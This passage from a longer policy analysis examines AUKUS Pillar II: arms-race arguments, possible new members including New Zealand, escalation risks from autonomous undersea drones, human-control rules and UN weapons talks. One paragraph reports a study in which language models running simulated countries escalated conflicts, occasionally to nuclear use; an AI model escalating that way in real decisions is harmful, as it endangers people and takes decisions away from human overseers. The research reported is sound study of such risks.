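In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University produced the estimate of Chinese spending from published purchasing contracts. It leaves out secret purchases and is now old, so the true figure is probably much higher. Britain's pledge is roughly $200 million, an eighth of that one-year estimate and about 1.5% of the Pentagon's request. The American and Australian shares would raise the Pillar II total, and the spending categories do not match exactly. Still, a Chinese official deciding how much to spend on military AI has more reason to worry about the far larger American programme than about Pillar II.

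None of the seven official statements attributes a specific Chinese weapon or programme to Pillar II. This is weaker evidence than the dates or the money. Wu described China as "not a challenge to anyone", and a government that presents itself that way is unlikely to announce that it is in an arms race.

The test may also have come too early. Deliveries under the signature project start in 2027, and China has had only since May 2026 to respond to the announcement. If Chinese purchases of minehunters, seabed sensors and port defences rose sharply after the first deliveries, and Chinese naval writers cited the allied drones as the reason, the case that Pillar II fuels an arms race would be much stronger.

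The AUKUS partners' response to Chinese forces is well documented, but the idea that Pillar II is prompting China to build new forces is still a conjecture. When the Pentagon launched its Replicator drone programme in 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers. AUKUS itself is a response to China's growing power. The Chinese forces that worry the allies were mostly under construction before Pillar II existed.

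### ASPI's tracker and the question of who came first

Defenders of the pact reply that China started arming first and is ahead in much of the relevant science. Their best-known evidence is China's lead in ASPI's research tracker, which counts each country's papers among the most-cited tenth in each field over five years. The 2023 figures covered papers from 2018 to 2022, most of which appeared before AUKUS could have influenced research. ASPI's longer 2024 study found that China led in three of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and in 57 in 2019–2023.

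That is good evidence that China did not take up this research because of Pillar II. It is weaker evidence of who is ahead militarily, because publishing research is not the same as building weapons, military laboratories keep much of their best work secret, and a ranking of single countries leaves out what three partners might achieve by pooling their research.

China's military AI programme predates Pillar II, as defenders point out, so Pillar II did not create it. But Pillar II could still fuel an arms race if it led China to expand that programme.

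Critics can also answer the argument from money. Harjani expects Pillar II to matter more than the submarines because it lets the three countries' forces and defence industries work together. He points to a council run by the deputy heads of the three militaries, which sets joint requirements, and to licence-free defence trade, which he calls "an underappreciated enabler". Connecting existing equipment can be cheap, so counting only new spending would miss the capability it adds. If common software lets an American crew use the sound from an Australian aircraft's sonobuoys, a Chinese submarine captain faces a larger search force even though nobody has bought another aircraft.

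Tzinieris and Leoni think such ties may become almost irreversible as the three countries merge their supply chains and industries. A Chinese planner who agreed would have to prepare for a combined force for decades, rather than wait for the next American election to break it up. But most of Tzinieris and Leoni's case rests on the submarines, and the software is far from that integrated. In 2026 the navies were still working towards a common baseline for autonomy. The critics' point is sound, but for now it is mostly about how Pillar II could change the military balance.

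### Japan, Canada and South Korea

New members would increase Pillar II's importance faster than new software would. Japan and South Korea have large defence industries and are close to China, so if they joined, the objection that Pillar II is too small to matter would be much weaker. The claim that the pact only deters would therefore be hardest to defend if it enlarged.

Harjani argues that a new partner would have to tie its military research and defence industry more closely to those of the AUKUS countries and work to their standards. If Japan and South Korea joined, they would be developing compatible forces on a common platform despite their long-strained relations. He thinks this could upset the calculations of other governments in the region and lead to "an escalating spiral of defence spending". He recommends that the partners publish the criteria for joining and say clearly what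 they plan, so that others don't assume the worst.

Much of this would happen anyway, which weakens the argument. Both countries are already American treaty allies, and in 2023 they agreed with Washington to share missile-warning data in real time. Japan was also raising its defence budget for other reasons, including China's build-up and North Korea's missiles. Pillar II would add British and Australian links and perhaps speed up joint development. Blaming it for a later rise in Chinese spending would require separating its effect from that of the older alliances, which Harjani doesn't attempt.

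So far the three candidates have received much less than membership:

- Japan has got furthest. In April 2024 the defence ministers said they were considering cooperation with it on Pillar II projects, though Australia then played down the idea of formal membership. That September the three leaders named maritime autonomous systems as the first area for joint work. Japan has since taken part in trials, including the remote launch of an aerial drone in 2025.
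- Canada expressed interest in 2023. In September 2024 the leaders said they were consulting it about possible projects.
- South Korea raised the possibility of taking part in spring 2024, soon after the announcement about Japan, and the leaders offered it the same consultations as Canada.

The Australian Submarine Agency's account of the May 2026 meeting mentions no new partner. There is no public sign that any of the three countries has gone beyond cooperating on particular projects or discussing such cooperation.

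Beijing reacted most sharply to Japan. The embassy in London told Japan to "learn lessons from history", and Mao and Wu said much the same. Wu also addressed reports that Canada might open talks, but he gave Canada no separate warning. These statements suggest that Beijing is troubled mainly by who belongs to Pillar II. Since no new country has fully joined, Harjani's prediction about defence spending remains untested.

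British MPs also urged caution about expansion, but for a different reason: Pillar II had delivered too little. In December 2025 Pollard told them that expansion could go ahead only if it clearly benefited Britain and the existing partners, the UK Defence Journal reported. In April 2026 the Defence Committee recommended that ministers pause any expansion and first secure "swift agreement" with Washington and Canberra on useful projects, according to London Loves Business' *MPs warn Aukus risks collapse amid funding delays and submarine shortages*. The committee still considered the strategic case for AUKUS sound, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of its report. Press accounts of the committee's advice do not mention an arms race, but a pause would still give the partners time to draw up the criteria that Harjani wants.

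Keeping the group small also has a drawback. Tzinieris and Leoni argue that a pact of three English-speaking countries alienates Asian governments, which have no say in it and don't want to choose between Washington and Beijing. They quote Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, who warned that small security groups should not "force countries to take sides". So the partners can offend Southeast Asia if they admit no new members and China if they do. Being more open about their plans would ease both objections but not remove them.

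### New Zealand

New Zealand has had the fullest public debate about joining Pillar II. Its centre-right government has been interested since taking office in late 2023. Foreign Minister Winston Peters called Pillar II a "possibility worth exploring", according to the Lowy Institute's *The power broker in New Zealand’s election has no foreign policy* (2026). He has pointed to possible gains for the economy, the armed forces and the space industry, and argues that an independent foreign policy never meant being non-aligned, as reported in Defsec's *Foreign Minister Peters lambasts AUKUS Pillar 2 detractors in NZIIA speech*.

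New Zealand officials have moved slowly. The Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II update and next steps* (2024) advised that taking part could support the country's security but would need "considerable and ongoing investment". Officials were also studying the risks of staying out, and whether Pillar II's technology was consistent with New Zealand's policies on disarmament and arms control. The briefing cites a poll in which 44% of New Zealanders supported exploring Pillar II and 22% opposed it, but these figures don't mean very much because 45% of those polled had not heard of AUKUS. By July 2025 officials had met the partners twice more in Canberra, but ministers had made no decision and set aside no money, according to the ministry's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025). In February 2026 the government still said it was only assessing the idea, according to Macaulay's *Is NZ defence and intelligence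 policy aligning with AUKUS* (2026).

The nuclear objection is the best known. New Zealand has barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships since the 1980s, which led the United States to suspend its defence obligations to the country in 1986. Pillar II is formally non-nuclear, and in 2023 Labour ministers accepted that it was separate from the submarines and told Beijing so (RNZ, 2024). In opposition, the party changed its position. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, ruled out both pillars in December 2024 and refused to work from a "nuclear-adjacent platform" (New Zealand Labour Party, 2024). The Spinoff's *What's in and what's out for Labour's 2026 campaign* reported that he would also withdraw New Zealand if the coalition had joined by the time he took office.

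Hipkins has a point, because the two pillars overlap in practice. In Project Scylla the Royal Navy launched and recovered drones from a submarine, and all British submarines are nuclear-powered. But New Zealand could choose projects that don't involve submarines. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon insists that the ban will stay. When his defence minister suggested in 2026 that a conversation about nuclear propulsion would be helpful, Luxon said there would be "no change to our nuclear-free position, period", according to Asia Pacific Report.

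Labour also objects to Pillar II for a reason unrelated to submarines. David Parker, then its foreign affairs spokesman, said New Zealand should not become a "force-multiplier" for one superpower's attempt to contain another. Helen Clark, a former Labour prime minister, and Don Brash, a former leader of the centre-right National Party, have also defended New Zealand's older, independent line. *New Zealand is reviving the ANZAC alliance*, published in The Conversation, replies that this line suited a period of muted rivalry between great powers, which is over. Brash reportedly told American officials in 2004 that the nuclear ban would be "gone by lunchtime" if he won power, so his opposition shows that the dispute is about more than reactors.

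The choice is harder for New Zealand because China is its largest trading partner, and critics fear that joining would antagonise Beijing. When Australian officials briefed New Zealand on Pillar II in February 2024, Zhang urged the countries involved not to go further down the "wrong and dangerous path" at the expense of their own security. New Zealand has a tiny navy and had only received a briefing, so Beijing's quick objection is easier to explain as resistance to another country aligning with Washington than as fear of New Zealand's military contribution.

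New Zealand's election of 7 November 2026 has left the question open. Labour opposed both pillars before the vote, and its foreign affairs spokeswoman, Vanushi Walters, called relations with the United States and China "equally important" in The Queenslander's *Palestine, defence, aid in dispute this NZ election* (2026). The Greens and Te Pāti Māori, Labour's likely partners, reject AUKUS altogether. The final count gave neither side a majority. Luxon's coalition of National, ACT and Peters's New Zealand First needs support from Opportunity, a centrist newcomer, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

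The parties were still negotiating on 6 December, according to The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026). Opportunity had published no foreign policy before the vote, but its leader, Qiulae Wong, had ruled out joining a government with Peters as foreign minister. The parties that are open to Pillar II could therefore stay in office while Peters, its most prominent advocate, loses his job.

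## Escalation by autonomous weapons and who controls their use

Escalation, in which a confrontation turns into a fight or a small fight into a larger one, can happen without an arms race. Two navies that haven't added a ship in ten years can still start a war by accident if one crew mistakes a harmless approach for an attack. So even if Pillar II never leads China to build anything extra, it could make war more likely by leaving such judgements to software.

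### How software could turn an incident into a fight

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, applies this worry to Pillar II in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. He praises the signature project for strengthening undersea awareness and strike options. He assumes that its payloads will use AI, though the governments have not said so. He bases his argument on how such systems work and cites no incidents or tests.

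His first concern is that if software misreads a signal, or provokes a response from the other side's machines, the situation can escalate faster than any officer can react. That danger is greatest in fields like air defence, where weapons arrive within seconds. Under water, a torpedo moving at 50 knots takes more than six minutes to cover ten kilometres, which would give a person some time to think. But that person may not know what is happening, because radio hardly reaches a submerged drone.

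Misread signals are a bigger problem underwater. A drone's sonar picks up echoes and engine noise rather than a picture, so a trawler dragging a net may sound much like a ship dragging an anchor across a cable. Mako warns that after an incident, investigators may struggle to tell whether an action was deliberate, accidental or a system error. In a crisis, a government that can't tell may well assume the action was deliberate.

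The remaining two risks come from how the partners work. Engineers can update a payload's software faster than testers can check it, and the three countries certify autonomous systems differently. In-flight retraining, which the partners tried in 2023, could deliver an untested error to a drone within hours. The partners' drones may also behave differently in the same situation because their software learned from different data, some of it classified. A commander who has watched an Australian drone hold its fire might wrongly expect a British one to do the same. Sharing one model would remove that inconsistency, but it would give all three fleets the same blind spots.

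*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a danger that exists even when AI works as intended. AI that makes nuclear forces easier to find can lead their owner to fear losing them in a first strike. China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on submarines, and allied crews using Pillar II's sonobuoy software to hunt for attack submarines could find a missile submarine instead. The AI work most useful for denial might therefore also be the most likely to frighten Beijing in a crisis.

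### What war games have found

Researchers have tested some of this in war games, though none of the games below modelled Pillar II. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which would weaken the officials' case. Because this was a single game, it shows one way that things could go wrong but not how often they would.

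*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with no human players. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now badly out of date. A bigger limitation is that they made national decisions, while the published Pillar II work is on recognising targets, sifting sound and coordinating vehicles.

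### A hypothetical encounter near a cable

The following case is invented, and the partners have not said they would operate a drone this way. It is 2029, and China is holding large exercises around Taiwan. An Australian underwater drone armed with a torpedo is guarding a data cable and has been out of radio contact for 30 hours. A Chinese survey ship slows above the cable and lowers something on a wire, which could be a water sampler or a cutting tool.

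People have the most influence before the drone leaves port. They decide where it patrols, how long it stays there, which vessels it may treat as targets, and whether it may fire without a new order.

If an underwater drone is not allowed to act on its own against a ship threatening a seabed cable, it can record the ship and surface to send a message. An officer ashore can then look up the ship, call it by radio or send an aircraft. This takes time, and the ship may already have cut the cable. Surfacing may also reveal the drone's position, and the message won't get through if someone jams the link.

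If the drone is allowed to fire on its own, its software compares the sounds it detects with its list of targets. A submarine crew can steer a Mk 48 torpedo after launch through a trailing wire, but if a drone has no crew and no radio link, nobody can correct its mistakes.

If an Australian drone attacks a Chinese ship without a human decision, people get involved only once the ship is sinking. Commanders may learn of the attack from Beijing before they receive the drone's data. They can call it an error, but Chinese leaders have little reason to believe them in the middle of a crisis, and the explanation becomes less convincing with each hour Australia waits to give it.

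Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, was moored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Unlike a moored mine, a drone can patrol close to a rival's ships in peacetime.

The danger in this example comes mostly from permitting the drones to fire on their own, and the partners could withhold that permission in peacetime without weakening deterrence much. A Chinese planner deciding whether to invade Taiwan cares what the drones would do during the invasion, not whether they can fire on a survey ship beforehand. Mako similarly proposes that the three countries agree on when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight and set up rapid communication channels for incidents.

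### Why losing a drone may calm a crisis

Drones may also make restraint easier, because nobody dies when one is lost. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through the same crises, and they escalated less when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down an aircraft with people aboard.

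Real cases fit this finding. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines. Washington protested, and China returned the glider five days later. The dispute would have been much harder to settle if the crew had seized a boat with sailors aboard.

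All of this evidence concerns drones that are attacked or captured. If the survey ship in the example had hauled the drone up in a net, Canberra could have protested and waited. The argument doesn't apply if the drone sinks the ship. Both sides may also take more risks because losing a drone matters less than losing a crewed vessel. Commanders may send drones where they wouldn't send a crew, and opponents may feel freer to attack them. There could then be more incidents, each less dangerous, and nobody has shown whether the overall danger would rise or fall.

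### What campaigners ask for and what the governments require

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots called on governments to start negotiating an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons that November. The campaign wants to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest so that people keep meaningful human control. Under this disputed standard, people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force well enough to be answerable for it.

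The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty. Users of autonomous weapons probably won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Since 2021 it has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For others, it recommends limits on targets, area and duration, and a human supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. An armed drone hunting ships could meet the limits on targets, area and duration, but it would fail the supervision requirement whenever it was out of contact.

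The three governments' own rules are looser:

- The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.
- Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government also said that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.
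- Australia relies on what it calls a system of control, in which legal reviews, testing, training and rules of engagement together are supposed to keep people in charge. Mako wants its forces to go further, with an explicit doctrine that says at which points a person must intervene and an independent body to review high-risk systems.

All three sets of rules allow the argument that people exercised their judgement before launch, when they chose the drone's operating area and targets. Most campaigners would reject that argument for a drone that spends days out of contact. The disagreement is therefore largely about when a person has to decide, which words like "appropriate" don't specify.

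### The UN talks and the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The draft text in early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). This is close to the British and American wording, which suggests that the three governments mainly objected to being bound by such a rule.

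Australia and Britain took a middle position. In May 2025 Australia welcomed progress on the draft in a UN statement on behalf of itself and 20 other countries, including Britain but not the United States (Permanent Mission of Australia, 2025). Yet Australia insisted that new international law was unnecessary, according to SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025). In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 criticised Britain for not joining the 42 countries, including France and Germany, that declared the draft ready for negotiation. By September 2026 the number of countries calling it ready had risen to 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

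Washington moved the other way, hardening its position during 2026, according to a senior diplomat cited in Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). American officials preferred something like guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war already apply, and formally approached at least six countries to win support. Countries at the meeting still agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons the next day, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

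The review conference in Geneva that November was supposed to decide the next step. Seven countries, including New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

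Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Moscow and Washington. At about two in the morning the draft still included language to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both phrases were gone. Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, though he attributes the objections in the last hours to Russia alone.

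Since 2018, China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. Hardly any real weapon fits that description, and an undersea drone that surfaces for orders does not. China can therefore support a ban in principle and keep building undersea drones much like the allied ones.

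A treaty would solve only part of the escalation problem. The UN talks are mainly about the laws of war, but a drone can start a war by sinking a ship that would be a lawful target in wartime. A treaty also might not cover software that misreads a sonar contact and passes it to a human commander, because such software may not count as an autonomous weapon. SIPRI (2025) warned that governments may be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

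### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China have also discussed the subject directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but this general principle doesn't mention weapons.

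Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent's version covers far more but is less firm. "Involved" could mean approving each shot or just choosing a patrol area, so both sides could keep that promise and still have the encounter near the cable.

### Whose hand is on Australia's drones

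Australian debate focuses less on whether a human decides to use autonomous weapons than on which country makes that decision. Transcend's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* criticizes the country for investing heavily in military autonomy with "barely any public or political debate". Australians do argue vigorously about AUKUS as a whole. Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, said in 2024 that the pact could turn Australia into the "51st state" of the United States. Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister from the conservative side, has also argued that it deprives Australia of its independence. Labor's 2023 national conference endorsed the pact over objections from unions and a group of members called Labor Against War.

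One fear is that Washington will exploit Australia's dependence. After the Pentagon finished its review in December 2025, the Greens senator David Shoebridge said the Trump administration would extract more from Australia "using whatever leverage they can" (Greene, *Pentagon AUKUS report*). He expected pressure to buy more American weapons.

Another fear is a war over Taiwan. In July 2025 newspapers reported that the Pentagon's Elbridge Colby had been asking Australia and Japan what they would do in such a war. Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, replied that the government of the day would decide, and not in advance. That position is clear in law, but shared drones could make it harder to follow in practice, since the allies have shown that one country can steer another's vehicle from across the world. If an American operator used an Australian drone against a Chinese ship,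 Beijing might still hold Australia responsible. Canberra can avoid this by refusing to hand over control, but that would mean refusing an ally during a crisis.

Australia tightened its export law in 2024 to qualify for the American licence exemption. An Australian laboratory can now share listed military technology with approved American partners without a permit, but a scientist who shares it without a permit with a Chinese colleague in the same building may face up to ten years in prison. Basic research is exempt. The Australian Academy of Science warned that the law would make it easier to work with the United States and Britain but harder to work with other countries.

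Defenders answer that Australian-built drones are changing the relationship. The Lowy Institute's *Drones give Australia a stronger hand in AUKUS* argues that Australia now supplies technology the United States wants, because its vast seas forced local companies to design cheap vehicles with long endurance. The evidence from Australia's two best-known sea drones is mixed.

Ghost Shark, the large underwater drone, is the more powerful one. Anduril Australia, which belongs to an American company, builds Australia's A$1.7 billion fleet in Sydney. Ghost Shark is closely related to the parent company's Dive-XL, which Britain and the United States are to use in Project CUTLASS, so the United States can buy much the same drone without asking Australia. Local production would help Australia replace losses in a war, but it gives the country little bargaining power.

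Bluebottle is closer to what the defenders have in mind. It is an uncrewed surface vessel, made by the Sydney company Ocius, that can stay at sea for months. The government is paying A$176 million for 40 more, which will bring the navy's fleet to 55, according to *AUKUS Pillar II developments* (McHerron, 2026). That is about A$4.4 million each. Australia has also agreed to provide some to Fiji, and Ocius will test the vessel for Japan's navy in 2027, the Lowy Institute reports. These deals give Australia influence in the region, but Bluebottle is mainly a surveillance vessel, and neither deal makes the United States depend on it.

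The best evidence for the bargaining argument is a third drone, the Speartooth, which travels underwater. C2 Robotics of Melbourne had delivered the first ones to the US Navy by October 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. But a first delivery doesn't make the US Navy dependent on the drone, and the navy has other suppliers. Australia needs submarines that only its two partners can provide. It has put the cost of the submarine plan at A$368 billion, more than two thousand times the Bluebottle order, and is also giving American shipyards US$3 billion, according to Greene. The drones make Australia less dependent at sea, but they don't yet give it much power over Washington.

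Mako looks for that power in the software. He argues that Australian companies should do more of the programming, testing and safety checks, because this would give Canberra practical leverage over how the partners design and use the systems. In the encounter near the cable, Canberra could enforce its own limits instead of trusting someone else's if Australian engineers could read and change the code that governs when a payload fires, rather than only build the hull. The partners have not said who will control that code in the signature project.
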